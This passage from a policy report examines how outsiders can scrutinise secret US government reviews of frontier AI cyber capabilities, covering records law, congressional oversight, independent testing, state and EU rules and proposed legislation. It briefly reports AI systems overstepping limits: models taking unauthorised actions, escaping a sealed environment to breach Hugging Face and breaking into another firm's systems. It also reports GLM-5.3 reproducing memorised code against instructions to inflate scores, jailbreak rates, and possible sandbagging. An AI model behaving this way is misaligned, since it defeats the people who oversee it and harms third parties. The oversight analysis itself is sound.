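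The Act has opened one AI body to the public. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which included several technology executives. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group, sued the commission, and in 2020 a federal judge ruled that it had to hold open meetings and release its records. The commission, unlike the companies at the August briefing, was a formal body whose appointed members wrote joint recommendations. Officials can avoid the Act by not setting up such a body.

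### What Congress can demand

FOIA covers only records that already exist, but members of Congress can ask officials to explain a decision that nobody wrote down. In a June letter, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing its research "to the extent possible". On 3 August, five Democratic senators sent a much longer list of questions about limits on access to AI models.

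Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), contains nine numbered requests. The senators asked which officials decide on restrictions, whether independent experts can take part in the benchmarking, and how a company can appeal. They also asked how the government records the changes it asks a developer to make to a model, including those it requests informally. An answer could reveal what OpenAI changed before it released GPT-5.6.

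The senators asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Any reply they received had not publicly settled the main questions by mid-October. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups argued in a 9 September letter that Congress needs the full framework while it considers its own rules for frontier models.

Senators who write a letter on their own cannot force officials to answer, but a committee can issue a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony. FOIA's exemptions do not permit agencies to withhold information from Congress, so a committee with authority over the subject could demand all 60 pages. The president might claim executive privilege, and the dispute could last for years. The majority party usually controls a committee's subpoenas, and if it is also the president's party, it may prefer to avoid a fight.

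A hearing is quicker. Senators could ask the National Cyber Director under oath whether anyone has turned down a request for early access and what happened next. The director could offer to answer in a closed session, but the senators could not then repeat classified answers to a hospital or a small developer.

### Auditors and inspectors general

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, accepts requests from committee leaders in both parties, so the minority can start an inquiry even when it cannot issue a subpoena. GAO staff with security clearances could compare the benchmark with what it is supposed to measure, or check whether officials treated similar models alike. They could publish their conclusions without revealing the benchmark's tasks. This would be a much better check on quality than a redacted copy of the framework, but a GAO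 review often takes a year or more.

The office also has trouble getting records from a reluctant White House. It sued Cheney in 2002 to find out whom the energy task force had met. A judge dismissed the case because the head of the office lacked standing, and the office did not appeal. By law, the president or the budget director can also block such a lawsuit by certifying that releasing the records would substantially harm the government's operations and that the records could fall under Exemption 5, which the government already claims for the framework.

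Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, can open an inquiry without a request from Congress. Those at the Treasury, Commerce, Homeland Security and the NSA could examine their own agency's part in the framework. But the cyber office and the science office have no inspector general, and the cyber office sent or held many of the records in the lawsuit. The Treasury and Homeland Security secretaries can stop an inquiry to protect national security, although Congress must be told. Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, so those who remain have reason to be careful about a programme the White House wants to keep secret.

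### Meeting logs and lobbying reports

Records of who met whom are less sensitive than the framework and can settle some simple disputes. A sign-in sheet, for example, would probably show how many companies attended on 4 August.

No general American law requires agencies to publish records of their meetings with companies. Krawiec could count the banks' contacts on the Volcker Rule because the regulators had chosen to post records of them. The White House budget office discloses its meetings about regulations under review, but nothing suggests that the August framework went through that process. Presidents decide whether to publish White House visitor logs. Barack Obama and Joe Biden released many of theirs, and Trump stopped the practice in 2017.

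Someone could still request part of the log. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit held that FOIA covers records of visits to White House offices that count as agencies, but not to the president's own office. If the companies signed in on 4 August to see staff of the National Cyber Director, those entries may be open to the public, but any entry for a visit by Nvidia's Jensen Huang to Trump the week before would not be. A log also leaves out telephone calls, such as those Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks reportedly made before Trump withdrew the May order, and seldom records what anyone said.

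Lobbying reports cover calls as well as visits. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, companies and lobbying firms that meet certain thresholds report each quarter how much they spent, which issues they worked on and which agencies they contacted. The reports covering July to September were due on 20 October. They could show that a company lobbied the cyber office on the June order, and a researcher could compare its spending before and after the order was signed.

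The reports do not have to name the officials contacted, give the dates or state what the company wanted. An employee who spends less than a fifth of their working time on lobbying does not count as a lobbyist, which probably excludes most chief executives. Under the Act, lobbying contacts do not include written answers to an official's request for specific information, or conversations with CAISI testers and most other career staff outside the Executive Office of the President. Lantern's developer could therefore persuade a CAISI tester to cut the time limit for each task from an hour to ten minutes without having to report the conversation.

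## What outsiders can test for themselves

Researchers can start testing a model on the day it goes on sale, while a court fight over the August framework could last more than a year. They can measure the model's hacking ability and compare the results with the developer's own. If something later goes wrong, they can check the incident against what the developer promised.

In these tests, success is better evidence than failure. A researcher who gets a model to write a working attack has shown that it can, regardless of earlier claims. If the researcher fails, the safeguards may have blocked the request, or the model may have needed better tools or more time, and a more patient criminal might still succeed.

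### Open models

Outsiders can learn a lot about a model whose parameters are public, such as GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model could build complete cyberattacks on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

These researchers work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and benefits when customers worry about open ones, but readers can compare their findings with two other assessments. CAISI had published one on 17 September, which also found that GLM-5.3 was unusually good at hacking for an open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute followed on 30 October. It found that the model was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*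 (2026).

The private testing company Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to carry out thirteen simulated attacks that drew on real incidents. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, was strongest on short technical tasks, according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

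Irregular also found a reason to distrust some high scores. It planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed code from memory. A model that has memorized the original program can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions, but this would not help it much with a hospital's private software. Sometimes the remembered code only confirmed what the model had already found, so memory does not explain all of these successes. Cutting off the internet does not solve the problem, because the model learned the code in training. When Irregular forbade GLM-5.3 to reproduce remembered code, the model repeatedly did so anyway.

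Outside testing therefore works best on the open models that the August framework reportedly leaves out.

### Closed models and the British tests

Most outsiders can test only the commercial version of a closed model, with its safeguards on. A university lab with an ordinary account would see the imaginary model Lantern solve only 10 of 100 tasks, and might conclude that it was fairly harmless. The developer can also change the filters from one week to the next, so a second lab may be unable to repeat the first lab's result.

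The UK AI Security Institute has had better access. Nolan reported that it deliberately turned off important cyber safeguards and gave the models internet access for the summer tests in which Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 took 19 unauthorised actions. Such tests are a good way to find out what a model can do, but they are weaker evidence of how the public version behaves.

The institute has published detailed results for closed models. Digital Today reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the institute's hardest hacking tasks on average, compared with 68.6% for Anthropic's Mythos. GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes to work out how a program operates without its source code, a task that might take a human expert about 12 hours. No model managed to break into a simulated industrial control system called Cooling Tower.

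Another of the institute's tests, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attacker must complete 32 steps in order, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GPT-5.5 finished in two of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) later used the same network to test a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 finished in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best two finished in six and seven of ten attempts.

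A hospital could use these results to judge how soon attackers might have good automated help, although the simulated network is easier to attack than a real one. Nobody defends it, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers made sure there was a way in. The institute's access to closed models also depends on the developers cooperating and on the US government, which objected in September, not objecting again.

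### Developers' own reports

When developers release a major model, they usually publish a system card, which reports how they tested the model and what risks they found. Developers of open models often publish a shorter document called a model card. Either can be good evidence, particularly when it contains something embarrassing to the company, but the company chooses the tests and settings and decides what to leave out.

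Z.ai wrote that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model scored 41.7% on PortBench, a private benchmark in which a model rewrites a program in another language, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. This is strong evidence against Z.ai's claim as a general statement about coding, though Z.ai may have been right about the tests it chose. Z.ai published no cyber results for GLM-5.2, so there was nothing to check on the framework's most important subject.

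Z.ai did publish some test details for its next model. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, describes one attempt at each of 869 hacking tasks, with time limits of two and six hours. Z.ai calculated the time from how fast each model produces text. Someone who timed the attempts with an ordinary clock might get a different score, even if neither side made a mistake. Set-up also affected scores in mathematics, where CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommended. CAISI first reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to make sure its own set-up worked.

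American system cards often include tests of versions without safeguards, which outsiders cannot repeat. Claims about the safeguards are easier to check. Anthropic reported that, in more than 99% of cases, its new filter for Fable blocked the technique Amazon had found. Suppose an outside lab had Amazon's prompts and got through 10 times in 300 attempts. The true success rate would probably be between about 2% and 6%, so Anthropic's figure would look wrong, at least for the version the lab tested.

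A tester described as independent may still rely on developers for work, which gives it some reason to be tactful about them. Irregular also runs evaluations of closed models for developers. Nolan reported that in one of these, Irregular's faulty configuration gave Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 unintended internet access, and the model then broke into another company's systems. The GLM-5.3 results are more convincing because several organisations with different interests reached similar conclusions.

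### What CAISI still publishes

CAISI kept publishing assessments after the Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that it had been ordered to stop. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials who gave the order, according to Gizmodo, and CAISI was expected to go on testing internally. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessment reports. But CAISI completed its GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July and released it nine days later (CAISI, 2026), while the agencies were still writing the August framework. The Kimi K3 results followed on 23 July and the GLM-5.3 assessment in September.

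Officials may have relaxed the order after Senator Budd's office sent its 26 June letter praising CAISI's public work on Chinese models, or the order may never have covered Chinese models. Both explanations are consistent with the three assessments, which are all of models from China.

This pattern began before June. The last assessments of American models on NIST's publication list appear to be the joint tests that the American and British institutes published in late 2024. Yet NIST describes CAISI's current mandate as covering American systems as well as those of adversaries. CAISI had published only a few of the evaluations it had completed by May, so most of its work was unavailable to the public long before the reported halt.

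CAISI does still publish some scores for American models, because it needs them for comparison. These figures come from its GLM-5.2 report:

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in the Chrome software that runs web programs, and measures how far a model gets towards taking control of the machine. CTF-Archive contains 285 difficult hacking puzzles. CAISI tested the American models with their outer safeguards disabled, although the training that makes a model refuse some requests was still in place. CAISI's results are therefore closer to what officials would see than a customer's own results would be.

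CAISI may also have stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick about reports that it had. The GLM-5.2 report supports the complaint. It has sections on general ability, hacking, safeguards and the hijacking of AI agents, but none on propaganda, although CAISI was supposed to study it under the administration's AI plan.

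The center also publishes guidance on testing, and it is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring how much AI improves people's ability to do a task. If officials can ask the public how to design that kind of test, they could probably have asked about the framework's definitions too.

### How many tasks are enough

Even a careful outside test can be too small to answer the question it was designed to answer. NIST warned in a guide to AI benchmarks that common ways of reporting results can fail to measure uncertainty accurately or mix up different meanings of performance.

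In an invented example, officials announce that they will review any model that can solve 55% of hacking tasks of a certain kind. A university lab writes 100 such tasks, and a model called Lantern, with its safeguards reduced, solves 60. That score is above the threshold, but Lantern might have solved fewer than 55 of another 100 tasks of the same kind.

The standard error measures how much a result would vary by chance. For a success rate *p* on *n* tasks, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a 60% success rate on 100 tasks, that is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or about 4.9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors each way. With a small correction, it runs from about 50% to 69%, so the lab cannot tell whether Lantern's true rate is above 55%.

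If Lantern solved 600 of 1,000 tasks, the interval would run from about 57% to 63%, entirely above the threshold. At the same success rate, nearly 400 tasks would be just enough to keep it there. The tasks also have to be reasonably independent, because ten versions of one flaw provide less evidence than ten different flaws.

Real results are often this uncertain. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts on the simulated network, which is compatible with a true success rate between about 2% and 40%. The 2.8-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos in the British tests could easily be due to chance, unless each model attempted about 2,000 tasks or the researchers compared them task by task.

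The formula also leaves out differences in how testers run a benchmark. In its July report, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points. In the Kimi K3 assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 24% on the same benchmark. The gap is larger than chance would usually produce, and a change in the set-up is a likely explanation.

A lab that tests Lantern on 1,000 tasks learns only how it performs on tasks like those. CAISI's two benchmarks show how much the choice of tasks can matter. A threshold of 50% on ExploitBench would cover Mythos Preview but not GPT-5.5. The same threshold on CTF-Archive would cover both, and Opus 4.8 would be too close to call. If the government's secret tasks are mostly about industrial equipment, Lantern might solve 80% of them or 20%, and the university's narrow interval of 57% to 63% would not predict which.

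### What developers must disclose by law

Rules in California, New York and the European Union require or encourage developers to publish more than they otherwise might. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply mainly to large developers of frontier models. The EU has its AI Act and the voluntary Code of Practice.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | What the public can read | What goes only to officials |
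|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Reports of serious incidents, usually within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar safety documents | Reports of serious incidents within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and Code | Duties apply since August 2025; the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026 | Summaries of safety documents, where needed to assess or reduce serious risks | Full model reports and incident reports |

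SB 53 is the most useful of these to an outside tester now. When a large developer releases a frontier model, it must summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. An independent test that contradicts a developer's report could lead to a legal case, though the developer would have a good defence if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

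The law does not require the developer to publish its test tasks. The developer can also black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, although it must describe the reason as far as those concerns allow. Californians cannot use the state's public records law to get the incident reports. The state's emergency services office is due to start publishing anonymised summaries of them in 2027, which may show how many incidents happened but not which company was responsible.

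New York's deadline for reporting incidents is shorter, but the law has so far produced nothing for outsiders to check. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal a state law, but a successful lawsuit could block one.

European officials will probably learn more than the public. Companies that follow the Code's safety chapter give the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model with systemic risk, and generally have to bring in independent evaluators. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. The public gets only summaries. A company that refuses the Code, as Meta did, can comply with the Act in another way.

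None of these rules would give outsiders the August framework's benchmark or threshold, but outsiders can still catch contradictions between a developer's summaries. If Lantern's developer said in its California summary that the model could not carry out a serious cyberattack, and in its European summary that the model needed strong safeguards against one, a careful reader of both might notice.

### Incidents and earlier assurances

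Outsiders can use an incident to test a promise that no benchmark covers, and the victim's logs are often the best independent evidence available. After OpenAI's models escaped their sealed environment in July, Hugging Face had its own records of what the models had done, so outsiders did not have to rely on OpenAI's account.

Outsiders will find it harder to establish whether a safeguard failed or someone forgot to switch it on. Irregular described the Meta incident as a configuration mistake rather than an escape from a sealed environment. If that is correct, the incident reflects badly on the people who set up the test but is weaker evidence about how Muse Spark behaves in a properly sealed environment. Outsiders would need the configuration files to check, and the company whose systems the model entered has not been publicly named.

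The legal definitions may also leave out incidents that people would want to know about. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls can qualify without hurting anyone, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach might not have met either description.

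Federal agencies have since proposed a broader definition. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) defines a control incident as significant uninstructed action by an AI agent that compromises its operator's rules or security measures, even if nobody is hurt. The agencies advise developers to notify the government and share information publicly, but both steps are voluntary. If developers follow the advice, outsiders will be able to compare many more incidents with what companies promised.

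### Which official claims outsiders can check

Outsiders can refute some claims about models already on sale. If officials shut down another model because it gave attackers a new ability, researchers could try the same prompts on its rivals, as Anthropic did with Fable. If officials said that Chinese open models were a year behind American ones at hacking, CAISI's own results would contradict them. GLM-5.2, released in June, had cyber skills similar to those of a model Anthropic released in February.

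Outsiders can only partly test claims of equal treatment. If two closed models had almost the same scores on every public benchmark and officials delayed only one, researchers would have good reason to ask why. But officials could answer that the models differed on the secret tasks, and no outsider could disprove that. Outsiders also cannot refute a claim that a model fell below the classified threshold, or that the secret benchmark is a good measure of danger.

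Outside researchers cannot check the government's claim that its testing makes models safer. Altman said OpenAI made many changes to GPT-5.6 during its talks with officials. Researchers can test the model OpenAI put on sale in July, but they have no copy of the June model to compare it with.

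## Changes that would restore scrutiny

Outsiders cannot check the government's secret tests by testing models themselves, so further scrutiny depends on officials releasing more information or Congress requiring them to. De Mooy would judge the August framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress can answer five questions: what makes a model covered, how long a review can last, who gets early access, what a developer can do about a wrong decision, and what the public will learn. The June order has partial answers to the first two and very little on the rest.

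### A public version of the framework

In September more than 25 organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. According to The Next Web, the signatories included Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right, and Free Press and Public Citizen on the left. They argued that the government has a fundamental responsibility to share how it reviews frontier models, and that secrecy could entrench the biggest labs while open-source developers work without that information. Groups that disagree about how strictly to regulate AI could sign because the letter concerns procedure, but they probably have no shared view of what a good test would look like.

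The Next Web points out that the letter does not address the argument that publication would help adversaries. It also suggests that briefing open-source developers would resolve most of the complaint about competition. That is probably right, but officials could also satisfy some of their best-organised critics by briefing another twenty companies in private, while hospitals and the public learned nothing.

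De Mooy wants a public, unclassified text that sets out which kinds of capability trigger a review, what standard of evidence applies, and how the NSA director decides. A developer could then predict, before it finished training a model, whether the model would face review. For Lantern, the imaginary hacking model, the trigger might be the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software without human help. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* notes that drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permitting already involve some combination of published criteria, public comment and records that outsiders can eventually review.

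Officials could defeat the purpose of a duty to publish a definition by publishing a vague one. "Presents national security risks," for example, would satisfy the duty without helping Lantern's developer. A reasonable test is whether two engineers who have never spoken to the officials would reach the same answer when applying the definition to the same model.

Developers could also get around the text by submitting a model for review and then training it further to make it better at hacking. De Mooy therefore wants the rules to cover significant changes after the main training run, as well as how widely the developer releases the model and whether it releases the weights.

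### A fingerprint of the secret test

Officials could also prove that they had not altered the benchmark to suit or punish a particular company, while keeping its contents secret for as long as necessary. They would need a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. A common one, SHA-256, produces a fingerprint usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the file changes the fingerprint completely.

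Suppose that on 1 September the testing agency finishes a file, *D*, containing its 100 hacking tasks, the scoring rules and the threshold of 60. It generates a random value, *r*, also 256 bits long, puts it in front of the file, and publishes this fingerprint in the Federal Register:

*H* = SHA-256(*r* followed by *D*)

A year later, when the tasks are no longer in use, the agency releases *r* and *D*. Anyone can run SHA-256 on them and see whether the result is *H*.

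The random value *r* stops people from guessing the threshold. If the agency published a fingerprint of the threshold alone, an outsider could calculate the fingerprint of every whole number from 0 to 100 and find the match in less than a second. With *r* in front, the outsider would also have to guess *r*, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values.

The agency cannot secretly substitute another file later, because it would need two files with the same fingerprint. Finding such a pair by brute force takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or roughly ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts a second.

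Suppose a company that has annoyed the White House submits a model in October, and the model solves 55 tasks. Officials who wanted to hold it back could quietly lower the threshold to 50. But when they released the file, either it would show the original threshold of 60, and the company could see it had been treated unfairly, or it would not match *H*.

Releasing the whole file would use up all 100 tasks at once. The agency could avoid this by giving the threshold and each task its own random value and fingerprint, 101 pairs in all. It could then reveal the threshold after a few months and 20 retired tasks each year, while keeping the other tasks secret.

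A matching fingerprint proves that the file existed by 1 September and has not changed since, but not that the testers used it. Someone who saw the test, such as the developer or an outside reviewer with a security clearance, would have to confirm that Lantern was tested on those tasks. Officials could also publish fingerprints of three files with different thresholds and later release whichever file suited them, so they would have to declare a single version in force at any time. If they corrected a faulty task, they could publish a new dated fingerprint, and outsiders could at least count the changes.

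A badly designed test would still match its fingerprint, *H*. For example, all 100 tasks might use the same programming language, or a ten-minute limit might hide most of Lantern's ability. Until the agency retires the tasks, only someone who can read them can catch such flaws.

### Reviewers with security clearances

In October the Federation of American Scientists proposed that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers as outside assessors. These centers do long-term research for the government but are not government agencies. The four suggested centers are MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They have secure buildings and technical staff, and their agreements with the government restrict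 outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP, a program in which outside assessors check the security of cloud services for agencies.

An assessor could read Lantern's 100 tasks and have the mistakes corrected before anyone relied on the score. The public would see none of this unless the assessor also published a short unclassified opinion on whether the benchmark measures what it is supposed to.

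These centers are independent of the developers but not of the government. The Federation mainly objects that the NSA both sets and applies the standard, yet the Federation's list includes the Institute for Defense Analyses center, which the NSA sponsors. The other three would be better choices, though the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors them too. Congress could add one or two university researchers who have clearances but no Defense Department contracts.

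The Federation accepts that another step would take time and money. Checking every model would use up part of the 30 days, but assessors could check the benchmark whenever officials changed it without delaying any release.

People without clearances could also do more. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended safe harbours, which protect outside evaluators from legal action, and protection for whistleblowers. A safe harbour would not give a university lab a version of Lantern without safeguards. Protected whistleblowers could expose evasions that no document would reveal, such as a developer training Lantern to fail certain tasks.

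### Deadlines, reasons and appeals

De Mooy wants a time limit on each review, after which the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power. A review could end in only five ways: release, release with conditions, limited release, a fixed delay while officials gather more evidence, or a restriction under a named law. Officials would have to explain each outcome in writing.

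Letting developers release a model once the review deadline passes protects them from indefinite delay, but it makes the quality of testing depend on staffing. Khan makes this point about OpenAI's similar plan for CAISI. Suppose five developers each submit six models a year and the testers can handle two 30-day reviews at a time, or about 24 a year. About six of the 30 models would be released unreviewed. Developers might also answer questions slowly so that the deadline passes before the review is finished. Officials could pause the countdown while they wait for answers, but then they could extend a review by asking more questions. De Mooy's proposed public log of waivers and extensions would make either tactic easier to spot.

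The developer would receive the written reasons, with narrow redactions for national security, and could appeal to a different government authority. If officials restricted a model, they would promptly notify the public and give the basis for the decision. De Mooy calls these minimum rights in other regulated fields, including export control. This overstates the protections in export control, because the 2018 Act exempts most decisions under it from ordinary court review.

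Officials could avoid all of this by making informal requests by telephone. When they asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, they issued no formal decision that anyone could appeal, and the White House could later deny that the company had needed permission. A rule on written reasons would have to cover informal requests to delay or change a model, perhaps by requiring officials to confirm them in writing within two days.

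### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed attempt to put such limits into law is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Broadly, this means a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

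Suppose the Secretary issued a provisional order against Lantern on 1 November. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. It could ask for a hearing by 11 November, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary would have to show the developer the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supported it. The provisional order would lapse by 16 December. Before then, the Secretary could replace it with a final order lasting 90 days, renewable only after a new finding based on current facts.

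This is far better than the letter Anthropic received in June, but it has large gaps. Courts could not review a provisional order before a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds, so a shutdown as short as Fable's might end before a judge could consider it. Congress would get a copy of the order within three days, but the public would not, because the Secretary has to publish only final orders, renewals and decisions to rescind. The Secretary also chooses the hearing officer, so the hearing would not be the appeal to a separate authority that De Mooy wants.

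Another provision might encourage secrecy. Before making the finding needed for a final order, the Secretary must prepare a technical assessment using any relevant methods the Secretary has published. A Secretary who had published no methods would not have to prepare the assessment.

Federal officials could also use only the FRONTIER Act to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. They could not use export controls for that purpose, but they might still use them by giving another reason. The June letter to Anthropic, for example, cited military-intelligence uses. A court could examine whether the stated reason was the real one, but only if the developer sued. The Center for American Progress would close this gap by requiring disclosure and court review whichever power officials used. It also suggests that Congress might be able to override a restriction. That would be a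 weaker check than it seems, because under a 1983 Supreme Court decision Congress can undo such an action only by passing a law, which the president can veto.

### Criteria for early access

The Federation proposes that NIST consult the directors of the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A company might qualify, for example, if it maintains software that many hospitals use, can keep the model secure and agrees to report the flaws it finds.

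Publishing the selection criteria would create very little security risk, because they would not help a thief decide whom to attack. A list of partners' names might, but officials could keep it private. Officials could still favour organisations they know by adding a phrase such as "other relevant factors" to the criteria. Publishing the number of applicants accepted and rejected, by sector and size, would make favouritism easier to notice. Even if the criteria were fair, Lantern's developer would not have to offer the model to every rural hospital that qualified.

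### Yearly figures and someone to enforce them

De Mooy's minimum for public disclosure includes yearly statistics on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. Customers could use these to see whether restrictions were common, and developers could use them to plan. With only a dozen reviews a year, people could sometimes guess which company a figure referred to, but they would usually already know if a well-known model had come out late.

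Officials should publish the length of every review, or at least the longest, because an average could hide a long delay. If they finished 11 reviews in 10 days each and held one model for 70, the average would be only 15 days. They could also keep awkward cases out of the figures by calling them conversations instead of reviews, which is another reason to record informal requests.

De Mooy writes that "a transparency obligation that carries no consequence is a suggestion". If officials failed to report, they would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures would end the programme unless Congress renewed it. An inspector general could read the underlying files and publish conclusions some months later. Since the cyber office has no inspector general, Congress would have to give another agency's inspector general authority over the whole programme. Congress would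 also need to limit agency heads' power to stop an inquiry.

### Audits of the developers

The FRONTIER Act would reveal more about developers than about the government's tests. The duties it imposes increase with a company's size, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

| Developer | How the bill defines it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
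| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish a safety framework; have an outside auditor check compliance every year |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

Khan objected that the annual audit in OpenAI's plan would test only whether a company followed its own rules. A developer with weak rules could pass easily. The bill's licensed verifiers would judge the rules themselves, report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time at least every six months, and refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours.

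Under the bill, a large developer would have to publish a summary of its compliance audit and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Khan argues that broad grounds for redaction can justify withholding almost anything unless someone with access to the unredacted copy can rule on disputes. The bill requires a justification for each redaction and lets the Commerce Department set standards for these justifications. But it exempts the verifiers' reports from FOIA, so requesters could not get them from the department.

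The developer would also choose and pay its auditor and verifier. The FRONTIER Act bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer or receiving payment that depends on the audit's result, but an auditor may still want the developer to hire it again next year. The Government Accountability Office would report annually on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry. Khan suggests that government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private profession, since there are only about five frontier labs.

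The bill's definition of a safety incident is broader than California's. Loss of control counts even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face probably would have qualified. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post on the bill, three of the four kinds of incident don't require harm.

The public would learn less than this suggests, because the incident reports are confidential. Congress and the president would get anonymised totals from 2028.

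The bill's computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations may also become outdated. The Commerce Department could raise it but not lower it, even though better training methods keep reducing the computing power needed to build a dangerous model.

Outsiders could also lose protections, because the bill would block state rules on the same subjects, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to its sponsors' summary. Large developers would have a year to publish their federal safety frameworks, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up incident reporting, but the bill doesn't delay the block on state rules. Khan warned of a similar gap in OpenAI's plan, in which state law would end before the federal system worked.

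### Where the bills stand

In June, Obernolte and Trahan released a U.S. House discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. De Mooy describes it as an attempt to fill the accountability gap left by the June order, with transparency duties, independent audits and security testing. The draft would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act turns one part of the draft into a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

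LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House received the bill on 23 July and referred it to two committees. In August, after the Hugging Face breach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, was pushing for a September committee vote and new language on containing models (Kelley (2026), *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer by 17 September, but none had reached the House floor.

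The AI Incident Reporting Act is narrower. De Mooy writes that it would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after receiving a report of a serious incident. Members of Congress would then learn of the incident without having to ask, but the public would depend on them to disclose it.

### Sharing results with allies

American testers could send their scores and methods to the British AI Security Institute as soon as they finished a review, even if the institute had to wait for the model itself. The institute has its own tasks and experts, so it might notice a weakness that the Americans missed. It also has a record of publishing its findings, so the public might eventually learn something too.

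The main drawback is that more people would have details of unrepaired flaws. To reduce this risk, testers could send the scores first and the details after the repairs. But they could also make the arrangement worthless by reporting only that Lantern had "completed testing", so an agreement would need to list what each side must send.

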